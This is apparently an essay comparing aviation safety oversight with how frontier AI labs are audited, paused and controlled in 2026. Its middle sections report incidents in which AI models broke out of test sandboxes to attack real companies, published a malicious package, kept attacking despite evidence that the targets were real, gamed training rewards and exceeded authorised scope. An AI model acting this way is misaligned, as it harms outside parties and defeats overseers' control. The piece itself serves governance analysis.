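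In October, OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Whatever the reason, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

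UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks. But a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors, and their agency can issue binding orders. Inspection can still fail. Supervisors had recorded 31 unresolved problems at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, and the Federal Reserve concluded that they hadn't pushed the bank hard enough to fix them.

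### How much an audit can establish

It is easy to read too much into a favourable report from an evaluator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels to make the differences between such reports clearer. Unlike aviation's similarly named development assurance levels, these describe how far an outsider can trust an audit's conclusion.

| Level | What auditors get | What they still can't rule out | Rough cost |
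|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks or a few months with one system, relying heavily on the company's word | Deliberate concealment, or practice that differs from the documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months with internal records, staff interviews and samples of training logs | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years of full access to every model, with authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
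| AAL-4 | Continuous checks by several teams, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Ways of cheating that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They acknowledge that the cost estimates are loose. Some of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would benefit from greater demand for audits, but these authors are also among the few people who have done this work.

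On this scale, Transluce's pilot looks like AAL-1 with some of the documents expected at AAL-2. METR's work at Anthropic is probably at AAL-2 or a little above. It falls short of AAL-3 because some subjects are off limits.

Brundage and colleagues also warn of "configuration drift", in which the product changes after the auditors have examined it. Something close to this happened with MCAS, when the FAA's engineers worked from a description of the weaker version. For AI the change could be a new tool, a looser filter or different instructions to the same model. At AAL-2, auditors have to confirm that the system they tested is the one in use. Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusion to lapse automatically when its assumptions no longer hold.

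### Who pays the inspector

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives unusually direct evidence on how payment affects inspectors. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues found that under this system auditors reported 7% of plants as breaking the limit for soot and dust, when the true figure was 59%. For a random group of plants, the researchers instead assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants cut their emissions. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much payment alone mattered. Judging a frontier model is also much harder than measuring soot, which should make it easier to get away with a false result.

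Brundage and colleagues propose several tests of independence. An auditor's pay must not depend on the findings, and lead auditors should hold no shares in the company. Auditors should wait before moving between an audit firm and a developer, and should keep audits separate from consulting. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees raises doubts about the firm's independence. That limit may be too strict for AI because there are so few frontier developers to audit.

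Current evaluators vary widely in their funding and commercial ties. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI supplies the computing power. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Accenture, whose AI business Faculty was Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, also sells Claude-based services to businesses under a partnership the two companies announced in 2025. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, states that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they examine, a condition Accenture doesn't appear to meet.

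### What is binding

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee that can insist on fixes. Each company picks and pays its own auditor. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the one-page accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies have since agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a first committee meeting by 31 January 2027.

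The accord could still have some legal effect. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can gradually change what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign them. Someone suing a developer after an accident could ask why it had no auditor when its competitors did.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The largest developers have to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require them to use any. An earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required annual independent audits. Under SB 53, each developer decides what its framework promises and can be fined up to $1 million per violation if it breaks them. The law is closer to American car regulation than to a type certificate, because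 the state acts after something has gone wrong. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, citing 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control".

When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025, they secured a commitment that the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee could halt a release. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to this committee, so an assessor's work could in principle lead to a veto. However, the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) sees early warning signs that the foundation isn't exercising enough oversight.

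| Arrangement | Who pays | Who sees what | Who can block a release | What is binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR has relied mainly on donations | METR sees most of what internal risk teams see | Anthropic | Anthropic can't veto findings |
| OpenAI's pilots | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI supplies computing power | Assessors see selected models, records and staff | OpenAI or its Foundation's committee | Short agreements on access and publication |
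| White House accord | Each company | The company and its auditor decide | The company | Nothing in the accord itself |
| California's SB 53 | Each company | The public sees frameworks; the state receives incident reports | The company | Reporting duties and the company's own framework |
| Proposed standards body | Undecided | Its testers would see models before release | Undecided | Nothing yet |

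The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI supports the bill. A legal duty would stop a company from removing the evaluators after an unwelcome report. To resemble type certification, though, the bill would also have to specify who can refuse a release and on what grounds.

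### Can an industry police itself?

In September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a joint standards body that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, who proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes rules for American stockbrokers and is funded by them. Elon Musk suggested that rival companies, including Chinese ones, test each other's models.

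*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) argues that industry groups have been key to improving safety in both aviation and nuclear power. The best-known nuclear example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American power companies founded after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. INPO sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect and grade each plant, and a poor grade can raise the plant's insurance costs. These inspectors understand the work, and every company had a reason to care about safety at the weakest one, because another meltdown could have closed them all. AI companies may have a similar interest in each other's safety after the Hugging Face break-in.

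The chemical industry's experience is less encouraging. American manufacturers set up a programme called Responsible Care after the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India. In 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with other chemical companies and found that members were reducing pollution more slowly. The programme had no outside inspections at the time and didn't expel companies that ignored its rules, so a company could join for its reputation and change little.

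INPO had a government regulator behind it. For years INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but the company did not fix the problems. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's board that its managers were an embarrassment to the industry, and the top executives left. American power companies also mostly served separate regions, so they had little to lose by helping one another. Frontier developers compete for the same customers, and a body they control could set tests that its members already pass, or that a new competitor would struggle to afford.

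FINRA has more power than INPO because stockbrokers generally can't deal with the public without joining. It can fine or expel them, and a federal agency has to approve its rules. An AI body without that backing could still do good technical work, as the SAE committees do for aviation, by agreeing on test methods and how to report the results. But SAE's standards matter because a manufacturer that can't satisfy the FAA can't sell its aircraft. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools, such as a requirement that companies fix the problems testers find.

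## Control of changes, operating procedures and the authority to stop

A type certificate approves one exact design. It protects passengers only if the aircraft they board matches that design and the crew flies it the way the designers assumed. When either condition fails, somebody has to be able to ground the aircraft.

### Keeping track of what was built

Configuration control means keeping an exact record of what was built and requiring approval for every change. An aircraft maker gives each part a number and a revision, and records which revision went into which aircraft. If a supplier later discovers that it made a batch of bolts from the wrong alloy, the maker can look up which aircraft have them.

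Before changing a part, engineers check what else depends on it. For example, the program for the thrust-reverser lock from earlier sections relies partly on the altimeter to tell whether the aircraft is on the ground. If the program treats any height below ten feet as the ground, and a supplier replaces the altimeter with one that reports metres, the lock can release more than 30 feet up even though the program hasn't changed. The team can use the records that link each requirement to its code and tests to find which programs use the altimeter, and therefore which tests to repeat and which to skip.

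Under US rules, a change to an aircraft's design is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that matters to airworthiness. The manufacturer can approve minor changes by a method agreed with the FAA. Any other change is major, and the FAA has to approve new evidence for the changed parts and everything they affect. If a major change alters the aircraft's basic configuration or undermines the assumptions behind its original approval, the affected areas generally have to meet current rules rather than those used for the original approval.

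An aircraft can also end up different from its approved design without anyone intending it, because factory workers often have to take apart finished work to repair something next to it.

### Alaska Airlines Flight 1282

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a three-month-old Boeing 737-9 as it climbed through 14,830 feet near Portland, Oregon. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening where some airlines have an extra exit. Eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug* (2025), the four bolts that should have stopped the plug from sliding upwards had been missing since the aircraft left the factory, and the plug had moved up by fractions of an inch on earlier flights.

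The problem began with five damaged rivets beside the plug. On 6 September 2023, a contract mechanic recorded that he had replaced them, but he had confused the aircraft with another, and Boeing's inspectors found that the rivets had only been repainted. On 18 September, Boeing workers removed the bolts and opened the plug so that the contractor could replace the rivets.

Boeing's procedure required workers to create a removal record before removing the plug. That record would have cancelled the plug's earlier inspection approval, listed the steps for refitting it and required an inspector's signature at the end. Someone had noted in Boeing's tracking log the day before that any removal had to be written up first, but nobody created the record. By the evening of 19 September someone had closed the plug, while no member of the specialist door team was on duty. A photograph that workers texted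 to each other that evening shows no bolts in the three visible positions. The next day an inspector signed off the rivet job after checking in the computer that all its steps were complete. She did not look at the aircraft, and wall panels already covered the plug.

One missing record therefore defeated several safeguards. Boeing's system still listed the plug as inspected and accepted, so it did not prompt anyone to refit or check the bolts. The NTSB never established who opened the plug or who closed it.

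Investigators mostly blamed the organisation. The worker who usually opened door plugs was on leave, and the removal procedure was so complicated that people had been getting it wrong for at least ten years. Boeing and the FAA had recorded 16 regulatory compliance problems with the procedure between 2018 and 2023. FAA audits at the factory in the year to September 2023 produced 68 findings, but none specifically mentioned the procedure. The NTSB listed the FAA's weak oversight as a contributing cause.

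Boeing has since rewritten the procedure, and new door workers have to do each task ten times under supervision. A 737 can no longer move to the next position on the line with key work unfinished unless managers have assessed the risk and planned for it. The most convincing fix is a change to the plug itself, because it doesn't depend on anyone remembering a form. Boeing and its supplier have developed extra catches that hold the plug even without the bolts, and workers can't fit the wall panels until the catches are engaged. Lanyards will keep any removed bolt hanging where it can be seen. As of May 2025, Boeing didn't expect to put the new design on new aircraft until 2026.

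The FAA also capped production of the 737 MAX at 38 aircraft a month. It raised the cap to 42 in October 2025 and to 47 in May 2026, after what it called a capstone review of the production lines, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing’s Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*. Boeing had tested its production system at the higher rate before the final review. The cap was a useful middle course because airlines kept getting aircraft while Boeing's poor factory discipline limited its growth. The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production* describes faster output as crucial to Boeing's efforts to pay down debt and catch up with Airbus. Approval didn't guarantee that Boeing could sustain the new rate, and in September Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reported that it was struggling to do so because its wing production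 lagged.

### What checklists prevent

Pilots' checklists grew out of a crash on 30 October 1935. Boeing's Model 299, the prototype of the B-17 bomber, crashed on take-off during Army trials in Ohio after the crew forgot to release a lock that kept the tail surfaces from moving in the wind while the aircraft was parked. Two men died. Army pilots concluded that the aircraft had too many steps to remember, though it wasn't too hard to fly, and they wrote a short checklist for each stage of a flight. The usual account is that the Army's first dozen of these bombers then flew 1.8 million miles without a serious accident, although nobody can separate the effect of the checklists from that of the crews' training.

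A checklist suits steps that are simple, familiar and disastrous to omit. It can't teach someone to fly or help with a hazard its author didn't foresee. Airline pilots usually set the controls from memory and then use the list to confirm what they did, so a step stays undone only if they miss it twice.

Pilots sometimes forget a step and then fail to catch the mistake with the checklist. In August 1987, a Northwest Airlines crew in Detroit took off without extending the wing flaps, and 156 people died. The pilots had skipped the taxi checklist, and the alarm that should have warned them had no power. A year later in Dallas, a Delta crew went through the checklist. One pilot read out "flaps", another gave the standard reply, and the aircraft took off with its flaps up, killing 14 people. NASA researchers Key Dismukes and Ben Berman later observed 60 airline flights and counted 899 deviations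 from procedure, 194 of which involved checklists. Crews caught fewer than a fifth of the 899. When using checklists, pilots sometimes answered without looking, worked from memory, or put an item off after an interruption and never returned to it.

Hospitals that imported the practice have had mixed results. In a 2009 study of eight hospitals that adopted a 19-item surgical checklist, deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%. After the Canadian province of Ontario pressed all its hospitals to use such checklists, a study of 101 of them found that deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily have been chance. The first study had no control group, so it may have overstated the benefit. Staff who had helped to introduce a checklist may also have used it more seriously than staff who were ordered to use one.

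### Who can stop the machine

On a Toyota assembly line, any worker who sees a problem can pull a cord or press a button to call a team leader, without needing proof or permission. If the two of them can't fix it before the car reaches the end of that work area, the line stops. Most calls don't stop the line, and Toyota accepts the cost of stopping for the others because finding the same fault later in hundreds of finished cars would be more expensive.

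Regulators need more evidence before they act. The FAA issues an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design. Airlines then have to make the inspection or repair by a deadline, usually at their own expense. In an emergency, the FAA can require the work before the next flight, which grounds the fleet. After the Alaska Airlines accident, the airline immediately stopped flying its 737-9s, and an FAA directive the next day, 6 January, covered all 171 affected aircraft. Mechanics had inspected nearly all of them by the end of January and found the bolts in place on every aircraft they inspected. The grounding was still not a mistake, because nobody could have known this when the FAA ordered it.

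The FAA had been slower to ground the 737 MAX in 2019. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash. The FAA waited two more days, until satellite data showed that the two crashed flights had followed similar paths. The American grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing roughly $20 billion.

Operations can sometimes restart before a failure is fully explained. In January 2013 the FAA grounded Boeing's 787 after two batteries overheated, one of which caught fire. The FAA let the aircraft return to service about three months later, before investigators knew why the batteries had failed. Boeing had changed the battery and put it in a steel box that vented smoke overboard, and tests showed that the box would contain another failure.

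A vehicle recall is the weakest of these methods because owners can usually keep driving the car. An American car maker that finds a safety defect has to notify NHTSA within five working days, send owners a letter and offer a free repair.

Takata, a Japanese supplier, made airbag inflators with ammonium nitrate, an explosive that becomes unstable after years of heat and humidity. In a crash, the inflator could burst and fire metal fragments at the driver. An inflator burst in a Honda in Alabama in 2004. Honda's first recall, in 2008, covered about 4,000 cars, and the recalls became nationwide only in the mid-2010s. They eventually covered about 67 million inflators in the United States, where the defect has killed at least 28 people. Takata had given car makers false test data, and pleaded guilty to fraud in 2017. Replacement parts were so scarce that some drivers received new inflators of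 the same basic design, which mechanics later had to replace. Owners couldn't safely switch the airbags off, because most of them would still have protected people in a crash.

| Way of stopping | Who may stop | On what evidence | Who bears the cost | What permits a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota's cord | Any worker on the line | A suspected fault | Toyota | The worker and team leader deal with the fault |
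| Airworthiness directive | The regulator | An unsafe condition likely in other aircraft of the design | Usually the airline | The required inspection or repair |
| Fleet grounding | The regulator, or an airline for its own fleet | A serious accident or a strong suspicion of a shared defect | Airlines first, then often the manufacturer | A fix that the regulator accepts |
| Vehicle recall | The manufacturer, or NHTSA by order | A safety defect | The manufacturer pays for repairs; drivers bear the risk until then | Most cars never stop |

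A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can recall it far more completely than any car maker can recall a car. But if the developer has published the weights, it is in a worse position than even the car makers that used Takata airbags, because those companies could at least find most owners through vehicle registrations.

### Anthropic's open test environments

If the crew of the Model 299 had moved the controls before take-off, they would have felt that the controls were locked. Anthropic's hacking tests in 2026 lacked a similarly simple check. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but the machines it was using were online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to an unnoticed misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environment.

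The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated computer and retrieve hidden information. In one, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online, broke in, and obtained passwords and several hundred rows of data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then concluded that the company was real and stopped. All three models needed only basic hacking techniques.

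Someone could have found the open connection by trying to reach an outside address from inside the test environment. Anthropic lists this kind of check among the measures that could have prevented the incidents, along with watching the logs as the tests ran. On 23 July, its review first found transcripts that suggested internet access. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and confirmed the three incidents the next day. It was right to stop on suspicion, before it had confirmation, which is also how Toyota's cord works.

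The new rules for outside testers, in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), read much like a preflight checklist:

- Verify before every evaluation that the test environment has no internet access.
- Have the model try to escape first, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.
- Confirm that the task can be solved, because a model that can't reach its target tends to look elsewhere. Two of the three incidents began this way.
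- Write boundaries as instructions. "You should not access the internet" remains valid if someone gets the network settings wrong, while "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
- Monitor the run continuously, and end it if the model goes out of bounds.

The weak point is likely to be how testers carry out the first item. A tester who reads the settings file to confirm that a sandbox is sealed repeats the mistake of the inspector who checked the computer and not the aircraft. Something similar has already happened in training at Anthropic, where automated monitors flagged faulty environments and human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

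Procedure explains only part of what happened. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, but it withdrew that view after finding that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. Its later search also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, so the isolation had been failing for about six months before anyone noticed. A scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

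### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped work several times that summer and autumn. In one early case, staff trying out a model built to work alone for long periods saw behaviour that OpenAI's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what staff had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access under monitoring. This was a good use of a limited trial because the problem appeared while few people had the model.

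The larger pauses followed the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. That run restarted on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports "great cost and delays". OpenAI had never before paused AI development over safety, according to Fortune (2026), and Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic was the second leading lab to disclose such a pause. OpenAI said it had not paused all research, training or products.

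| Stop | Who stopped | On what evidence | Who bore the cost | What permitted a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training, summer | OpenAI | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that Astra might reach the Critical level | OpenAI | OpenAI's new security requirements, applied to each type of work |
| Anthropic's hacking tests and riskier training, from July | Anthropic | Transcripts showing internet access | Mainly Anthropic | Anthropic's new checks; some training environments were still closed on 31 August |
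| OpenAI's most capable models, from 20 September | OpenAI | An agent that got online during training | OpenAI | Repairs, attack exercises and a bar on internet access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Poor results in internal tests | OpenAI, and customers who were expecting the model | OpenAI decides |

In every row, the company that stopped also decided, or will decide, when to restart. OpenAI's September pause is the clearest case. The Tribune reports that OpenAI resumed training and internal use of the frontier models on 1 October, after 11 days, once it had made repairs and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. OpenAI made that decision itself and announced it more than three weeks later. Boeing, by comparison, had to satisfy the FAA before it could raise production by a few aircraft a month.

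Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could fully explain its models' behaviour before resuming. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of its biased reasoning and found no single root cause. The 787 is a reasonable precedent for resuming without a full explanation, provided the containment works. But the FAA had reviewed the tests of Boeing's steel box, whereas the two companies mostly reviewed their own tests.

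OpenAI also has a rule that resembles Toyota's cord. If its monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams are paged. OpenAI expects them to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a sensible default because the teams are expected to stop when they are unsure. The company published the rule in August, yet on 20 September the run continued for two and a half hours after the alert. Staff need to practise a rule like this as much as pilots need to practise a cockpit checklist.

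OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is more encouraging. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI dropped its planned October launch before any customer had the model.

### Reassessing a model that changes every few weeks

Aircraft engineers don't reassess the whole aircraft after every change. They keep the work manageable by showing what a change doesn't affect. A developer who objects that its product changes too often for aircraft-style change control may be assuming that every change requires a full reassessment.

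They can do the same for most of an AI system. The developer would keep a record of the weights, instructions, tools, permissions, filters, network settings and monitors in use, and after each change would recheck only the claims that depend on the part that changed. If the shop with the refund agent raises its limit per refund from $100 to $200, the most it can lose in a day without approval rises to $10,000, and nobody has to retest the model to work that out.

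The weights are the exception, because further training for one purpose can change how the model behaves elsewhere. The objection is therefore partly right. Each new set of weights needs a broad set of tests, most of which can run automatically overnight, but a slow, careful assessment like an aircraft's is realistic only for larger changes.

Small changes still add up. Suppose each has a 0.5% chance of breaking a safeguard without anyone noticing. After 100 of them, the chance that at least one has done so is:

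1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

Checking each change isn't enough on its own, so a developer should also test the whole set of safeguards on a regular schedule.

Anthropic has shown that a frontier developer can temporarily pause changes. By spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, and incorrect settings had caused some runs to train accidentally on the model's written reasoning, which could teach the model to hide its thinking. In April the company froze all changes to these environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of them and readmitted those only after someone had fixed and re-certified them. Most of the environments presumably needed no repair, so the freeze delayed a lot of sound work. But slowing changes is the obvious remedy when review can't keep up with them. The FAA did roughly the same when it capped Boeing's production.

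Developers can also go back to an earlier saved copy of a model, whereas aircraft makers can't restore a half-built aircraft to an earlier state. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was learning to game its rewards. It returned to a copy saved three days earlier, changed the training environments and continued from there.

### Does competition punish whoever stops?

In 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause if its safeguards fell short. It weakened that pledge in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones set the pace. Lab employees made a similar point about competitive pressure in their open letter, and Jensen Huang rejected it, saying that nobody forces a lab to ship.

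The events of 2026 partly support Huang and show that companies can stop despite competition. OpenAI shelved a finished model. Two months after weakening its pledge, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. The teams had to meet strict criteria before going back. Both companies later interrupted training too.

But these stops were short and partial, so they don't show what a company would do if it needed a year to make a model safe while its rivals kept going, which is the situation Anthropic's old promise was meant to cover. Suppose a new model leads the market for eight weeks before a rival catches up. A company that pauses for two weeks loses a quarter of that lead if the rival carries on, and none of it if both pause. A company that paused alone for a year would lose the whole lead and fall far behind.

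A pause probably does more competitive harm to an AI developer than to an aircraft maker. In spring 2026 Boeing had unfilled orders for more than 6,200 aircraft, and AviationPros reports that a new customer for a 737 MAX would have to wait until the 2030s. An airline annoyed by a delay can't easily switch to Airbus, because Airbus also has a long queue and the airline's pilots would need retraining. But a business that uses a frontier model can often switch to another within days.

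Even in aviation, a grounding hurts the company whose aircraft is on the ground while its competitor keeps selling. Regulation leaves that cost in place, but it takes the decision away from the people who would pay for it and lets them expect that a competitor with the same defect would face the same order. Anthropic's original pledge tried to achieve some of this voluntarily, by settling the decision before the company came under pressure. Under the new version, the company would decide whether to stop just when stopping looked most expensive.

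Both companies now say they want a common arrangement. According to Fortune, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that it was time to build tools for coordinating the pace "across labs and across countries". Anthropic distinguishes between a company slowing its own work and the whole field slowing together, and wants a lawful, verifiable and effective mechanism for the latter "as soon as possible". Lawfulness matters because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and labs that privately agreed to slow down together could be breaking it.

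## Reporting incidents and investigating accidents

A company that finds and fixes a fault protects its own customers, but other companies may have the same fault. In 1974, American airlines had no reliable way to warn each other.

On 1 December that year, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud and rough air. The controller cleared the crew for the approach when they were 44 nautical miles out at 7,000 feet. The captain took this as permission to descend at once to 1,800 feet. He noticed that the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for one route into the area, but decided it didn't apply to him. The controller assumed the crew would keep clear of the ground. The Boeing 727 hit a Virginia mountainside about 25 miles from the airport, killing all 92 people on board.

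Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same early descent on the same approach. They landed safely, later worked out what they had done, and reported it to an anonymous programme that United had started in January. According to the NTSB's accident report, *Trans World Airlines, Inc., Boeing 727-231, N54328* (1975), United contacted the Dulles tower and sent its own pilots a reminder, but saw no need to recommend anything to the FAA. NASA ASRS's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) gives a slightly different account, in which the FAA did learn of the circumstances. Either way, there was no established way to pass the warning to other airlines.

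Witnesses told the NTSB that pilots and controllers kept quiet about hazards because they feared punishment. But TWA and the US Air Force had both told the FAA that pilots could misunderstand the phrase "cleared for the approach", and the FAA still had not resolved the confusion.

### Reporting to NASA instead of the regulator

In May 1975 the FAA announced an incident reporting programme and promised not to punish people who used it. Pilots had reason to distrust this promise because the FAA could suspend their licences, so the FAA brought in NASA, which does not license pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. The FAA pays for it and grants the immunity, while NASA receives and analyses the reports.

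A pilot who has descended too early can report it to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) by describing the event on a form and writing a name and phone number on a strip at the top. A NASA analyst may call with questions before returning the strip, which is date-stamped as proof that the pilot reported. Analysts also remove other identifying details, such as the airline and the exact date, before adding the report to a public database. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts whoever can fix it. By 1996 the system had processed more than 338,000 reports without revealing any reporter's identity, according to ASRS.

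The immunity is narrower than many people assume. The FAA can't use the report itself against the pilot. If it learns of the violation some other way, it can still put the violation on record, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot:

- broke the rule by accident and not deliberately;
- reported within ten days;
- has had no other violation on record in the past five years;
- did not show a lack of qualification or competence.

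Reports of accidents and crimes are excluded, and NASA passes them to the authorities with the names attached. Many airlines similarly distinguish honest mistakes from recklessness among their own staff, an approach known as just culture.

The reports can reveal a hazard but not how common it is, because nobody knows what share of events people report. Pilots also send most of the reports. In March 1996, airline pilots sent 1,815 of the 2,568, while mechanics, cabin crew, military staff and others together sent 33.

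AI engineers could use a similar service, but removing names would protect them less because there are only a handful of frontier developers. A description of the test environment might be enough to identify the company, and perhaps the team.

### Learning from ordinary flights

Airlines also collect evidence that doesn't depend on anyone reporting a mistake. Onboard recorders store measurements such as speed, height and engine power throughout every flight. The airline downloads the data, and software flags unusual events, such as a steep descent close to the ground. One such descent may be bad luck, but 40 at the same airport suggest a problem with the approach. A trusted gatekeeper, often from the pilots' union, can contact the crew without telling managers who they were. If the FAA has approved the programme, it can't use the data to punish pilots except for criminal or deliberate acts.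 Such software could have flagged United's early descent in 1974 even if the crew had never noticed it.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) uses such data to choose safety improvements. The FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed it in the late 1990s, after a White House commission called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. Its analysts studied past crashes and scored each possible remedy by how many of them it might have prevented and how practical it was. Members then adopted most of the chosen remedies voluntarily. An early priority was equipment that warns pilots of terrain ahead, which people had been calling for since the TWA crash (Werfelman, 2024).

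The FAA reports that the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. CAST's measure of this risk weights each crash by the share of people on board who died. If one crash kills everyone and another kills a quarter of those on board, in a year with ten million flights, the risk is:

(1 + 0.25) ÷ 10 million = 0.125 per million flights

American airlines flew roughly 10 million flights a year, so a single crash that killed everyone on board added 0.1 per million to that year's figure. The result therefore depends heavily on the years chosen. The mid-1990s included several such crashes, while no passenger died in a US airline accident in 2007 or 2008.

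The FAA also attributes the fall only partly to CAST, alongside new aircraft, regulations and other work. These causes overlap, since the FAA also made terrain warnings compulsory. By Barnett and Reig Torra's figures, the worldwide risk per boarding roughly halved between 1988–1997 and 1998–2007, so some improvement would probably have happened without CAST. CAST very likely helped, but nobody can say how much of the 83% fall it caused.

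### Investigating without blame

After an aircraft accident, investigators work under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that established the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Under Annex 13, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Courts can still punish people, but in separate proceedings. The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation, and the countries where the aircraft's designer, manufacturer and operator are based can send representatives. Investigators must be independent of the regulator. They should issue a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, a final one within a year.

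The NTSB began in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA. Congress made it fully independent in 1975, while it was investigating the crash of TWA 514. At the public hearing, FAA witnesses testified that they hadn't known pilots might misunderstand the clearance. The NTSB concluded that the evidence didn't support this testimony, and it listed the FAA's failure to act as a contributing factor. Investigators who worked for the FAA would have found it much harder to write those findings. The hearing is also evidence against the claim that aviation became safe through standards rather than open debate.

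The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can demand documents and testimony, and US law bars the use of its conclusions in lawsuits for damages. It needs industry expertise, so it lets manufacturers, airlines and unions supply engineers and pilots, but not lawyers. It writes the analysis itself and controls what the participants release. In June 2024, after a Boeing executive discussed the Alaska Airlines door plug investigation with reporters, the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to investigative information.

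### Compulsory crash reports and the Cruise case

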